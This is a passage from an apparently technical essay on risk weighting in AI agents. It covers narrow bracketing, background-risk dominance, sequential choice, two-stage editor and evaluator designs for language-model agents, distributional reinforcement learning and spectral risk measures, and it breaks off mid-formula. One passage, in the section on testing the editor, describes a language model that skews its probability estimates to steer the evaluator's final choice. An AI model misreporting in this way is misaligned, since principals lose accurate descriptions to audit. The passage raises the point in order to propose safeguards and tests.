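Evaluating each decision separately is called narrow bracketing. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that it can lead almost any agent to choose a dominated combination of options. The risky gain in the 1981 experiment is the risky loss with $1,000 added to every outcome, but an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters from 1992 values the gain at $246 and the loss at −$588, only $834 apart. Somebody can exploit the $166 shortfall. The agent avoids a dominated combination in the original pair because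 it values the risky gain at $246, just above the sure $240. But if the sure amounts are a gain of $250 and a loss of $600, it takes the sure gain and the risky loss, and is $150 worse off for certain than if it had made the opposite choices.

They prove that such a pair of independent choices exists whenever adding a fixed amount to a lottery's outcomes changes its certainty equivalent by a different amount. Among expected-utility maximisers, the only exceptions are those with constant absolute risk aversion, whose willingness to take a given gamble does not depend on how much they already have. This construction also does not work against an agent with linear utility and a single weighting function for all outcomes, even if g = 0.61.

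That agent is still vulnerable if the choices depend on the same draw. Suppose there are 100 tickets, one of which wins $1,000, and a seller offers them one at a time for $50 each. The agent values every ticket at $55, so it buys all of them, paying $5,000 for a certain $1,000. An agent that holds all 100 tickets but gives a 1% chance a weight of only 0.1% will sell each ticket for $2, giving up a certain $1,000 for $200. With linear utility, only a weight of exactly 1% avoids both losses at every price.

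Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the 1981 experiment with students in London and a representative sample of Americans. Some participants saw two separate choices, while others chose among the four possible totals:

| Setting | Dominated pair, two separate choices | Dominated pair, totals shown |
|---|---|---|
| London, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| London, small hypothetical stakes | 34% | Not tested |
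| London, large hypothetical stakes | 54% | Not tested |
| United States, large hypothetical stakes | 66% | 6% |

The contrast between the columns is strong evidence of narrow bracketing, since the same totals were available in both. The result was less clear-cut for another pair of choices, where on average 50% of the Americans chose the dominated combination when the choices were separate and 29% still did when they saw the totals. The researchers say they have no good explanation for this.

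They also estimate that about 89% of people bracket narrowly. That figure assumes that everyone has the same preferences, but a weaker calculation also suggests that narrow bracketing is common. In two survey groups that faced the same options grouped differently, at most a third of the choices could have come from people who considered all their choices together and preferred more money to less.

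Bracketing can be partial. In *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, Ke and Zhang (2026) study agents that sort their sources of income into groups and evaluate risk jointly only within each group. They show that larger groups make it easier to respect dominance.

Asking a language model each question in a fresh conversation imposes narrow bracketing, because the model cannot combine its choices. If a model manages one budget over many decisions, researchers should therefore also give it a test like the one above, with unfamiliar amounts, that presents some pairs as separate choices and others as totals.

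### What background risk does to a long shot

An agent's total is uncertain because of background risk as well as its other decisions. Its principal may own investments, face lawsuits or depend on an uncertain market. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if lottery X has a higher mean than lottery Y, there is some independent background risk Z such that X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z. Conversely, if such a Z exists, X must have the higher mean.

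The proof starts by comparing the two lotteries' chances of exceeding each outcome level. X may have the higher chance at some levels and Y at others, but the differences added up over all levels equal the difference in means, which favours X. Adding noise replaces the difference at each level with a weighted average of the differences at nearby levels. If the noise is spread almost evenly over the range of the lotteries, this average favours X. It is difficult to ensure this at every level, including the extremes, and that requirement determines what kind of noise is suitable.

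Neither a sure $11 nor a 1% chance of $1,000 dominates the other in isolation. Suppose we add background risk with a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of a central peak. A larger scale b makes the density fall more slowly, and the standard deviation is b√2. If the peak is at zero, the chance that the background exceeds a positive amount t is ½e^(−t/b).

For any t above $1,000, the chances that the total exceeds t are

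with the sure $11: ½e^(−(t−11)/b)

with the lottery: 0.99 × ½e^(−t/b) + 0.01 × ½e^(−(t−1000)/b)

Dividing both by ½e^(−t/b) removes t. The sure $11 is at least as likely to exceed every such level if

e^(11/b) ≥ 0.99 + 0.01e^(1000/b)

At b = $5,200 the left side is 1.0021176 and the right side is 1.0021204, so the condition fails. At b = $5,300 they are 1.0020776 and 1.0020765, so it holds. Below the peak, the sure $11 has the advantage at any scale. A theorem in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) covers the levels in between, so the value of b at which the two sides are equal, about $5,271, is the exact threshold for dominance.

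Larger sure amounts need much less noise:

| Sure amount | Scale b at which it dominates a 1% chance of $1,000 | Standard deviation of the background |
|---|---|---|
| $55 | $344 | $486 |
| $20 | $783 | $1,110 |
| $15 | $1,290 | $1,830 |
| $11 | $5,270 | $7,450 |
| $10.10 | $49,800 | $70,500 |

The same method also limits underweighting. Once the background scale b reaches about $4,620, the lottery dominates a sure $9. At a scale of $5,300, an agent that respects dominance in its totals must therefore value the lottery at between $9 and $11. Under linear utility, the weight inferred from that value must lie between 0.9% and 1.1%. A first-order screen on the isolated menu would allow any weight between 0% and 100%.

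Most agents can get this benefit without checking for dominance. Suppose the agent with linear utility and g = 0.61 applies the rank-dependent rule to its total rather than to the lottery alone. At b = $5,300, it values the 1% chance of $1,000 at just under $10, compared with $55 in isolation. In isolation, the prize is always the best outcome, so its weight comes from the steep end of w. With the background included, the prize raises a total that could be anywhere in the ranking. The steep and shallow parts of w then largely cancel, because the slope of w averages exactly 1 between 0 and 1.

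### Small gambles and large backgrounds

Mu and colleagues use this effect to question a familiar pattern of caution. Many people refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. Their theorem compares two numbers. The riskiness R of a gamble X with a positive mean is the solution to

E[e^(−X/R)] = 1

where E is the average over the gamble's outcomes. The second number measures how slowly the background's density falls in its lower tail, and for a Laplace distribution it equals b. Accepting the gamble is dominant if R is no larger than this number.

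For the $11/$10 gamble, R is about $110, so Laplace background risk with a standard deviation of $156 is enough. An investor with $100,000 in a stock index fund faces a daily standard deviation of about $1,000. If that investor refuses the gamble, they either violate dominance or do not fully combine the gamble with their other risks. Mu and colleagues conclude that no theory can reconcile small-stakes risk aversion, respect for dominance and full attention to plausible background risk. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, background risk with a standard deviation of only $62 is enough to make an agent accept.

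The same calculation applies to GPT-4.1. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, it valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 7.57 tokens, so it would usually take a sure 8 over the gamble. But the gamble dominates the sure 8 if the background risk has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least about 34 tokens. If GPT-4.1 were managing a budget with that much independent uncertainty, taking the sure 8 would be a mistake whatever its principal's attitude to risk.

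Dominance requires much more background risk when the accident is rare. Paying $9,000 to remove a 1% chance of losing $1 million becomes dominant when the background risk has a scale of about $4.6 million, and refusing to pay $11,000 becomes dominant at about $5.3 million. A large company might have that much background risk, but a household almost certainly does not. The risk of the accident must also be independent of the background risk. If the accident is most likely in a year when the company is already in trouble, the theorem does not apply.

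### The tails nobody can observe

Whether a sure $11 dominates the lottery depends on the shape of the background noise as well as its size. Noise with a fixed maximum cannot produce dominance, because only the lottery can bring the total to that maximum plus $1,000. Normally distributed noise also fails, because its tails thin out too quickly. With a standard deviation of $100,000, the lottery is still more likely than the sure $11 to reach totals about 19 standard deviations above average. Such totals have a probability below 10^(−70), but they are enough to prevent dominance.

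Pomatto and colleagues avoid this by using noise that is about 99% normal and 1% heavy-tailed. In their example, the noise added to an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 has a standard deviation of $3,525. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about $85 has the same effect on that gamble. Nobody could distinguish such tails in ordinary data, so a principal cannot verify that a background risk meets the theorem's condition.

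A limit on the possible totals can help. Mu and colleagues show that if wealth cannot fall below zero, normal noise is enough for dominance in the $11/$10 gamble, provided its standard deviation is at least $3,319 around a mean of $100,000. For the long shot, dominance fails at high totals, so the corresponding assumption is a ceiling on the total. A principal could reasonably ignore a failure of dominance only at totals it will never reach, but it would then be relying on a judgement about which outcomes matter and not on dominance alone.

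Independent background risk never changes the choices of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, which seems to contradict the theorem. But if the background risk has a heavy enough lower tail, the agent's expected utility is minus infinity whichever option it takes, so expected utility cannot rank the options. A principal who regards such an agent as reasonable can therefore reject the assumption that the background risk is heavy-tailed, but would then have to accept strong assumptions about very unlikely totals.

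### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, found the effect independently and built a decision theory on it. He proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no alternative first-order dominates it once the agent includes its background uncertainty. An agent that cares about the total value in the world has very large background uncertainty because it does not know how much value exists elsewhere.

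One of his examples uses a Laplace background with a scale of about 167 lives, which he considers implausibly small. An option causes one death with probability 50%, saves two lives with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. On average, it saves more lives than it takes if p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.2%. Dominance therefore comes very close to requiring risk neutrality in this case.

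It is much more permissive about long shots. The following table uses the same background and compares saving one life for certain with a chance of saving many:

| Lives saved if the long shot succeeds | Chance with an expected value of one life | Dominance rules out the long shot below | Dominance requires the long shot above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.73% | 1.33% |
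| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0015% | 0.60% |

Between the values in the last two columns, the agent may choose either option. This range is narrow for 10 lives, but for 1,000 lives its upper end is about 400 times its lower end. However many lives are at stake, dominance requires the long shot only if its chance of success is at least about 0.6%. Tarsney sees this as an advantage because it allows an agent to turn down a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff even when expected value favours taking it.

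This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to constrain a learned agent's probability weights. An agent that ignores a 0.5% chance of saving 1,000 lives can satisfy dominance here, although it gives up four expected lives. The cutoff also depends on the scale of the background risk, and would fall to about 0.0006% if that scale were 1,000 times larger. Tarsney's theory therefore has no fixed probability below which an agent may ignore an outcome.

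On Tarsney's view, uncertainty about distant events that the agent cannot affect can decide whether it may take a gamble here. He acknowledges that this seems implausible at first and defends it at length. His argument is more persuasive for an agent that is trying to increase the total value in the world than for one whose principal has asked it only to protect one factory, because the value of the rest of the world is not part of the second agent's task.

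### Plans that unfold in steps

A sequence of choices can produce a dominated outcome even if the agent thinks ahead. Consider an agent with linear utility and w(p) = p². On a single menu, it respects both first-order and second-order dominance. It is offered a game with two fair coins:

- If the first coin lands heads, the agent gets $100.
- If the first coin lands tails, the agent chooses between
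  - $40 for certain, and
  - a toss of the second coin, which pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails.

Before the first toss, the plan to gamble after tails offers a 75% chance of $100, worth 0.75² × 100 = $56.25. The plan to take the $40 is worth 40 + 0.5² × 60 = $55, so the agent prefers the plan to gamble. But after tails, the gamble is worth only 0.5² × 100 = $25, so it prefers the $40.

Suppose a naive agent, which does not foresee this change, starts with the safe plan. It pays $1 to switch to the gamble, and after tails it pays another $1 to switch back. It ends up $1 poorer after heads and $2 poorer after tails than if it had kept the safe plan.

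A sophisticated agent predicts its later choice and treats that choice as fixed. It expects to take the $40, so it values the game at $55. If it is offered a ticket that pays $98 unless both coins land tails, it values the ticket at 0.75² × 98 = $55.13 and takes it instead of playing. Foresight prevents the double payment but leads the agent to another dominated plan, since playing the game and gambling after tails would pay $100 in exactly the same cases as the ticket pays $98.

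A resolute agent plays the game and tosses the second coin because that was the plan. It gets a 75% chance of $100, but it has to turn down $40 when it would prefer to take it.

Expected-utility maximisers do not face this problem because they obey the sure-thing principle: if two plans give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Both plans pay $100 after heads, but the agent with w(p) = p² changes its preference once heads is no longer possible.

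The philosopher Lara Buchak defends agents of this kind in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her risk-weighted expected utility has the same form as rank-dependent utility, but she offers it as an account of rational choice. On her view, w can represent how far a chance of something better makes up for a lower guaranteed minimum, rather than a mistake about probability. This is separate from how much the agent values each outcome and how likely it thinks each one is. An agent may therefore care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst outcome or its spread. The chance of $100 after heads is part of the gamble before the first toss but is gone after tails, so we should expect the agent's preference to change.

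The philosopher R. A. Briggs replied in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that such preferences can lead an agent to adopt a strategy when an available alternative would be better in every state of the world. A defender of sophisticated choice can answer that the better strategy was not really available, because the agent would not have carried it out. This may excuse the agent at the moment of choice, but a principal still loses $2 in three cases out of four. Resolute choice avoids the loss, but its defenders must explain why a past plan should override a present preference.

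Resolute choice in a learned agent may be partly up to the designer, who can choose a whole policy in advance and have the software carry it out. A language model that reconsiders its remaining options at every step, without commitment to its earlier plan, may behave more like the naive agent. Risk weighting of Buchak's kind is therefore easier to defend if the agent applies it once, to complete plans. It will then also have less effect on small gambles. As Tarsney notes, Buchak's theory respects first-order dominance, so the results on background risk also apply to it.

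### The cost of screening whole policies

A policy specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might reach. To screen policies, software would have to list them, work out the probability distribution of each one's total outcome, add the background risk and compare the results. This would require information about which options the agent will face later and how the outcomes of different choices depend on one another. If two lotteries tend to succeed or fail together, their total can have a very different distribution than if they were independent, even though each lottery's own probabilities are the same.

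The number of policies grows quickly with the number of choices. Twenty separate choices with two options each have 1,048,576 combinations, and comparing every pair would take about 550 billion comparisons. The number grows even faster when later choices can depend on earlier events. If each step consists of a choice between two options followed by one of two chance events, there are 8 policies for two steps, about 2.1 billion for five and about 10^308 for ten. Each policy may also have many possible totals.

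Checking each step separately takes less computation and never deletes the wrong option if the probabilities are right. When one continuation dominates another from the same point, replacing the worse one improves the whole plan, and adding independent noise preserves the improvement. But this check misses cases like the 1981 pair, in which dominance appears only in the combined outcomes. Some bracketing may be unavoidable for an agent with limited computing power. Ke and Zhang cite Camara (2025), who derived a form of bracketing by studying computationally tractable decision rules.

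Ranking options by expected value avoids most of this work. The expected value of a total is the sum of the expected values of its parts, so the agent can consider unconnected choices separately and solve a sequence by working backwards from the last step. If the background risk is large and heavy-tailed enough compared with the stakes, the option with the highest expected value also dominates the others. Ranking by expected value is least reliable for rare losses that are large compared with the principal's other risks. In those cases, dominance may not single out an option even after a full calculation.

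## Separating the description of a problem from its evaluation

An agent that ranks its options by expected value will still ignore a 1% chance of an accident if the accident is missing from its list of outcomes. Dominance tests and valuation rules take that list as given, but a learned agent usually writes the list itself. One way to constrain the agent's risk weighting is to have a language model describe the decision problem in an editing stage, then have ordinary code apply a fixed rule to that description in an evaluation stage.

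### Editing operations

The two stages come from Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979, which used them to describe how people choose. Besides discarding dominated options, people may edit a problem in these ways:

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Coding | A worker who expected a $1,000 bonus and gets $600 records a loss of $400, not a gain of $600 |
| Combination | A 5% chance of $80 and another 5% chance of $80 become a 10% chance of $80 |
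| Segregation | A 70% chance of $150 and a 30% chance of $100 become a sure $100 plus a 70% chance of another $50 |
| Cancellation | Two options share a 20% chance of $60, so the person compares only the rest |
| Simplification | A 49% chance of $101 becomes an even chance of $100, and a one-in-a-million outcome disappears |

The result can depend on which operation comes first. When people set aside what the options have in common, they can make inconsistent choices, which Kahneman and Tversky called the "isolation effect." Tversky and Kahneman (1981) demonstrated it with a two-stage game. The first stage has a 75% chance of ending the game with no payout. Otherwise, the player gets either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but must choose between them before the game starts. Of the people who saw this version, 74% chose the sure $30. Another group saw the two stages combined into a single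 choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 58% of them chose the chance of $45.

An agent with g = 0.61 and linear utility makes both of these choices:

| Order of editing | Value of the $30 option | Value of the $45 option |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the shared first stage, then weight | $30.00 | 0.607 × 45 = $27.33 |
| Multiply the stages, then weight | 0.291 × 30 = $8.72 | 0.261 × 45 = $11.73 |

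The agent's weighting function is the same in both rows. An expected-value maximiser would take the $45 option either way, so cancelling a shared stage would not change its choice.

Simplifying the description of a problem can do harm whatever rule is used to evaluate it. Suppose a machine has 20 separate faults, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and no two occur together. Combining the faults first gives a 2% chance of the loss, or an average loss of $1,000. An editor that first drops every outcome with a probability below 0.5% leaves no risk in the description.

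### How a two-stage agent works

Suppose that an agent is about to move a company's database to a new server. A $30 backup would prevent a loss of $50,000 that occurs in 0.1% of such moves. A two-stage agent would handle the decision as follows:

1. **The language model describes the problem.** It fills in a fixed form with the options, the possible outcomes of each and their probabilities. Here it lists a certain cost of $30 with the backup, and a 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 without it.
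2. **Code puts the description in a standard form.** It measures all amounts from the same starting point, multiplies out any stages, merges equal outcomes and checks that each option's probabilities add up to 1. It can also remove dominated options. It does not round or cancel anything.
3. **Code applies the declared rule.** Under expected value, the move costs $30 with the backup and $50 without it, so the agent buys the backup.
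4. **The system saves the description and the values.** If the decision turns out badly, an auditor can see whether the fault lay in the list or in the rule.

The principal can change the agent's risk attitude by changing only the third step. Under expected value, the agent will pay up to $50 for the backup. With linear utility and the 1992 weighting function for losses, a 0.1% chance gets a weight of 0.84%, and the agent will pay up to $421.

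### Systems built in two stages

In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind. In their main example, a farmer in California has to decide which fruit to plant. For each unknown factor, such as the weather or the price of apples, the language model gives the three most likely values and labels each one from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Software converts the labels into probabilities and samples up to 64 possible futures, treating the factors as independent. The language model then ranks combinations of a future and a fruit in batches of 32. Software turns the rankings into utilities and picks the fruit with the highest average utility.

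With GPT-4, the best version of DeLLMa picked the most profitable fruit in 73.3% of 120 problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that answered directly, did so in 33.3%. In a similar test with stocks, the figures were 64.2% and 35%.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the 120 problems are all the possible menus of two or more fruits drawn from the same seven, and a single season's revenues determine every correct answer. The top fruit appears on 63 of the menus, so a system that always picked it when available would score at least 52.5%. The scores also measure how often a system picked the fruit that turned out best that season, which is different from how well it weighted the risks.

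The forecast probabilities contributed little to the accuracy of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. When Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with equal probabilities and used fewer samples, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 60% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems. Gemini 1.5 also got two fewer problems right, while Claude 3 got ten fewer.

One possible reason is that the two stages are not fully separate, because the language model can see its earlier likelihood labels when it ranks the combinations. In one example, GPT-4 justified its top choice partly by noting that the drought in that scenario was very likely. The ranking should measure only how good each outcome would be. An agent that also ranks by likelihood counts probability twice, once in the utilities and again when it averages them. If the ranking prompt kept the labels when the probabilities were made equal, the forecasts could still have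 influenced the result.

DeLLMa's design is especially unsuitable for rare disasters:

- **The list is too short.** A 1% chance of a frost that kills the trees will not be among the three most likely kinds of weather.
- **The labels are too coarse.** "Very unlikely" has to cover both 1% and 0.01%. If the software counts that label as 0.05 and the other two values as 0.9 and 0.5, the rare value gets a probability of 3.4%, which is 340 times too high for a 0.01% event.
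- **The sample is too small.** A 0.1% event has only a 6% chance of appearing in 64 futures.
- **Rankings hide the size of a loss.** A future that costs the farmer $5,000 and one that costs $5 million both come last in their batches, so they can end up with similar utilities.

An editor like this neglects most rare events and greatly overweights the few that it lists, whatever rule the evaluation stage applies.

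Later systems do more of the work in code. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) tested a calendar assistant on requests that lacked up to four necessary details. In the two-stage version, a small language model judged only whether all the details were available, and a fixed rule then either booked the meeting or asked a question. With four details missing, this version succeeded in every run, compared with 10% of runs for a single prompt that left the decision to the language model.

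The separate stages also made failures easier to trace. With Llama 3 (8B) and one missing detail, the two-stage assistant succeeded 75% of the time. The records showed that the model had usually identified the missing detail and the rule had correctly called for a question, but the assistant then asked about something the user had already supplied. When Sun restricted the questions to the missing details, the success rate rose to 100%. In another experiment, the system had to identify a person from a partial description. In the hardest scenario, it succeeded 35% of the time with or without the rule in the language model's prompt, and 100% of the time when code applied the rule.

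In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) take some of the probabilities from records instead of asking a language model for them. In their main test, an agent helps customers whose phones are not working properly. Software reduces each past conversation to a few facts, such as which checks the agent has made and whether the phone works yet. It then counts how often each fault occurred, and a standard algorithm finds the best next step for every combination of facts. The language model handles only the turns this solution does not cover.

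The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B solved 29% of the tasks alone and 96% as part of this system. This gain is weak evidence about probability weighting, because Vatsa and Eiers found that success depended on making every check, in almost any order, and Qwen had mostly failed by passing customers to a human too early. A simulated coding task with known probabilities gives more direct evidence. The algorithm decided as well with a language model's probability estimates as with the true ones, while the language model did worse when it chose for itself, so in that task, at least, the weakness was in evaluation rather than description.

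### When the weighting moves into the editor

A fixed evaluation rule doesn't remove the risk weighting if the editor can supply its own. Suppose that the agent moving the database lists the possible loss in only 30% of runs. Whenever it lists the loss, it states the correct probability of 0.1%. Across all runs, the event gets an average weight of

0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 0 = 0.03%

At that weight, the backup is worth $15 on average, so it looks too expensive at $30, although its actual value is $50. The evaluator always applies expected value correctly, but the agent as a whole underweights the loss by a factor of more than three.

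The agent buys the backup in 30% of runs. Its average cost is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 50 = $44 per move, compared with $30 if it always bought the backup. Averaging the probabilities from many runs usually reduces errors, but here it raises the average cost to $50. The averaged description always contains a 0.03% chance, so the agent never buys the backup.

The evaluator cannot correct the omission by giving losses more weight. If it multiplied every weight by three and a third, the average would be right, but the agent would pay up to $167 in the runs that list the loss and still nothing in the others.

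A better method is to keep every event that any run lists and average its probability only over the runs that list it. Ten independent runs would then include the loss 97% of the time. But runs of the same language model are seldom independent, and if the wording of the task leads the model to omit the loss, it may do so in every run. This method also keeps hazards the model invents, and each invented 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 adds $50 to the apparent cost of an option.

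The omission also distorts the measurement of weights from choices. The agent never buys the backup more than 30% of the time, however cheap it is, so a researcher who looks for the price at which it buys half the time will conclude that the loss has no weight. A researcher who averages the highest price it would pay in each run gets $15, or a weight of 0.03%. *PlanU* (2025) distinguishes the randomness of the environment from the variation in a language model's own answers. In this example, the 0.1% comes from the environment and the 30% from the model, and neither estimate separates them.

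Asking the agent for its beliefs may not reveal the problem either. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* studies medical diagnoses in which a language model can report a condition as present or absent, or defer the decision. The same diagnosis can fit different losses depending on the model's beliefs, so a separate prompt asks for the probability of the condition. This is a sensible way to distinguish beliefs from preferences when the possible outcomes are known. But the prompt names the condition, and an agent that correctly answers "0.1%" when asked about a database failure might still leave that failure off its own list of possible outcomes.

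A checklist from outside the model is more reliable. In the phone-support system, the list of checks comes from the company's troubleshooting guide, so a fault that never occurred in the past data is still on the list, though it comes last. Vatsa and Eiers tested Qwen on tasks that each contained such a fault. The two-stage version solved nearly all of them in all three attempts, while Qwen alone did so for fewer than half. However, putting the fault last is acceptable only when the agent can wait. If it had to decide in advance whether to buy a backup, an estimated probability of zero would never justify the purchase.

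An editor could also add an "anything else" outcome, with a probability based on how often unlisted losses have occurred. That could justify keeping money in reserve but not buying the $30 backup, because the evaluator would have no information about whether a backup prevents the unlisted loss.

### Testing the editor

The most direct test uses problems with a known answer. A researcher could give the agent records of 10,000 database moves, ten of which ended in a $50,000 loss, and ask it to describe the next move several hundred times. Multiplying how often the description includes the loss by the probability it states when it does gives the effective probability. An agent that lists the loss in 30% of runs at 0.1% has the same effective probability as one that always lists it at 0.03%, but the first needs a checklist so that it stops omitting the loss, while the second needs better estimates.

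The researcher should also replace the loss with an equally likely gain, such as a $50,000 rebate. If the editor lists the gain in 60% of runs and the loss in 30%, it has its own optimistic risk attitude.

Another test changes the declared rule and checks whether the description changes too. Suppose the cautious rule gives small chances of a loss about twice their probability, and the editor triples its estimate when it learns that the agent is using this rule:

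| | Evaluated with expected value | Evaluated with the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Description written for expected value (0.1%) | $50 | $100 |
| Description written for the cautious rule (0.3%) | $150 | $300 |

These amounts are the most the agent would pay for the backup. The principal asked for twice the caution and got six times the caution. Running only the matching pairs would give $50 and $300 without showing where the increase came from. Swapping the descriptions shows that the editor contributed a factor of three.

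*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses instructions that would suit a related test. One tells the language model to act if the probability of an event is above 33%, another says that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offers a bet at 2:1 odds. An expected-utility maximiser would treat the three alike. If a model's stated probability changes with the instruction, the instruction is affecting its description of the problem as well as its choice.

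The simplest safeguard is to have the editor write the description in a separate conversation that does not include the evaluator's rule for weighting outcomes. If the conversation showed that the agent buys the backup whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.06%, the editor could determine the choice by writing 0.05% or 0.07%. This can happen without deliberate deception, because training that rewards the final choice can push the estimates towards whatever produces that choice. Developers should therefore train the editor only on the accuracy of its descriptions.

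The editor still needs information about what the principal cares about to choose which outcomes to list. It may also infer the rule from the subject, since most people expect a pension fund, for example, to be careful. Hiding the rule therefore makes biased editing less likely but cannot replace the other tests.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the two stages. Ordinary methods learn only the average return of each action, where the return is the total reward from that point on. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the return's whole distribution, and the designer can then apply a risk rule to it.

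Will Dabney and colleagues made this separation in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their network takes a fraction between 0 and 1 and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return. For example, 0.5 gives the median, and 0.01 gives a return that the agent falls short of 1% of the time. Averaging the outputs over evenly spread fractions gives the expected return, while drawing more of the fractions from the low end makes the agent cautious. One of the sampling rules they tried was the 1992 weighting function, with g = 0.71.

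The separation is incomplete because the return depends on the agent's later actions, and the agent chooses those actions using the risk rule. One example is a rule that scores choices only by the average of their worst half of outcomes, applied to the earlier game with two coins, where heads pays $100 and tails leaves a choice between $40 and a second toss for $100 or nothing.

Before the game, the plan to toss the second coin gives a 75% chance of $100. The worst half of its outcomes is split equally between $0 and $100, so the agent values the plan at $50. It values the plan to take the $40 at only $40. After tails, however, the worst half of the second toss's outcomes is $0, so the agent takes the $40.

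There are three ways to apply the rule, and they give different values for the game:

| | Once, to the total | At each step, to the values of the next step | At each step, to the distribution of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with a choice after tails | $50 | $40 | $40 |
| Same game, but the second toss is compulsory | $50 | $0 | $50 |

The last column shows the usual distributional method. In the first game, it fails to find the plan that is best for the total. In the second, it gives a different result from the step-by-step rule, which assigns the second toss a value of zero after tails and then gives that branch all the weight. Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that the usual method can settle on a policy that is optimal neither for the risk of the total nor for the step-by-step version of the rule.

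An agent can keep to the better plan by remembering a target. If the target is $100, the agent tosses the second coin after tails, because tossing leaves an average shortfall of $50 while taking the $40 leaves a shortfall of $60. Lim and Malik's modified method also carries a target forward, adjusting it for the rewards already received. Evaluation then depends on what has happened so far as well as what may happen next.

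### Writing the weights down

A spectral risk measure states the weights explicitly. It lists the possible costs from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average:

M = ∫ σ(u) q(u) du

Here u runs from 0 to 1, q(u) is the cost at quantile u, and σ(u) is the weight on that quantile. The weights average 1 and never fall as the costs rise. If σ(u) = 1 everywhere, M is the expected cost. An outcome's decision weight is the area under σ over the quantiles it occupies, so M is a rank-dependent rule with linear utility.

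If σ(u) = 2u, the worst outcome, with probability p, occupies the quantiles from 1 − p to 1, and the area under σ over that range is 1 − (1 − p)². A 0.1% chance of the worst outcome then gets a weight of 0.2%, and the agent will pay up to about $100 for the database backup. A principal that controls the evaluation stage can also cap σ, which imposes the limit on decision weights that screening a menu cannot impose.

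*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a spectral measure to language-model agents that use tools. Before each step, the software samples several possible outputs, scores how unsafe each one is, and calculates M from the least safe part of the distribution. It then compares M with what remains of a single budget for the whole task, so a risky early step leaves less of the budget for later ones.

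This rule ignores costs below a chosen quantile, so it cannot distinguish two actions that differ only in their ordinary costs. It also cannot weight an outcome that never appears in the sample. With 20 samples, a disaster with a probability of 0.1% is absent 98% of the time. When it is absent, a steep σ puts extra weight on the worst ordinary outcomes, so the agent becomes more cautious about small problems while still ignoring the disaster.

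### Whose risk rule

Once the rule is explicit, somebody has to choose it. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether an artificial agent acts on behalf of its user or of somebody who oversees many agents, such as a designer or regulator. The two may reasonably want different attitudes to the same risk, because a gamble that is frightening to take once can be almost safe when repeated thousands of times.

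Suppose the backup costs $70 and each of 10,000 customers is about to move a database. A customer whose rule is σ(u) = 2u will buy the backup, since it is worth about $100 to them. The company that runs the agents considers all the customers together. Backing up every database would cost $700,000, and skipping the backups would lead to about ten losses, costing $500,000 in total. If the losses are independent, their total will exceed the cost of the backups only about 8% of the time, so the company would rather skip the backups.

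The company's calculation is a good reason for near risk neutrality if the company will compensate the customers who lose their data. If each customer bears their own loss, the average result does not help the ten who lose $50,000. The calculation also fails if the losses are not independent, for example because a single software fault could destroy all 10,000 databases on the same day.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes agents that represent their users from agents that are more like off-the-shelf tools. A representative should share its user's attitude to risk. A tool can have a fixed attitude suited to its job, as long as users know what that attitude is. The paper also discusses what limits should apply, since an agent that copies a reckless user's attitude to risk may endanger other people.

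An agent that copies a user's choices may also copy distortions that the user would not defend. Someone who weights a 0.1% chance of a loss at 0.84% would pay $421 to avoid an expected loss of $50. On Lara Buchak's view, that could be a reasonable concern about the worst outcome. It could also be a misjudgement that the person would correct after seeing the figures. A two-stage agent can show them the probability, the price and the weight, and ask whether they want to keep that weight. If they do, and only their own money is at stake, the evaluator should use it.

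The case is different when the losses fall on others. A customer who is willing to risk a database may not own the data in it, and the people whose records it holds have not agreed to the risk. A regulator could set a minimum weight for those losses, such as their true probability, and let users choose only how much more cautious to be. The minimum would also have to cover the editing stage, because a required weight of 0.1% has no effect if the loss is missing from the list.

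## Training a chosen risk attitude into the model

A risk rule written in code controls only the decisions that pass through it. A language model that answers a question directly, or picks its own next step while using tools, still acts on the risk attitude its training produced. The main alternative to external stages is to train the model to have the risk attitude the principal wants.

### What each method adjusts

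Supervised fine-tuning pairs each question with the answer that the target attitude would give. It adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that define the network) to make that answer more likely. For a choice between lotteries R and S with target answer y, training minimises the average of

−ln p(y | R, S)

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of answers, a better one y and a worse one y′. It minimises the average of

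−ln σ(β × [ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) − ln(p(y′)/p₀(y′))])

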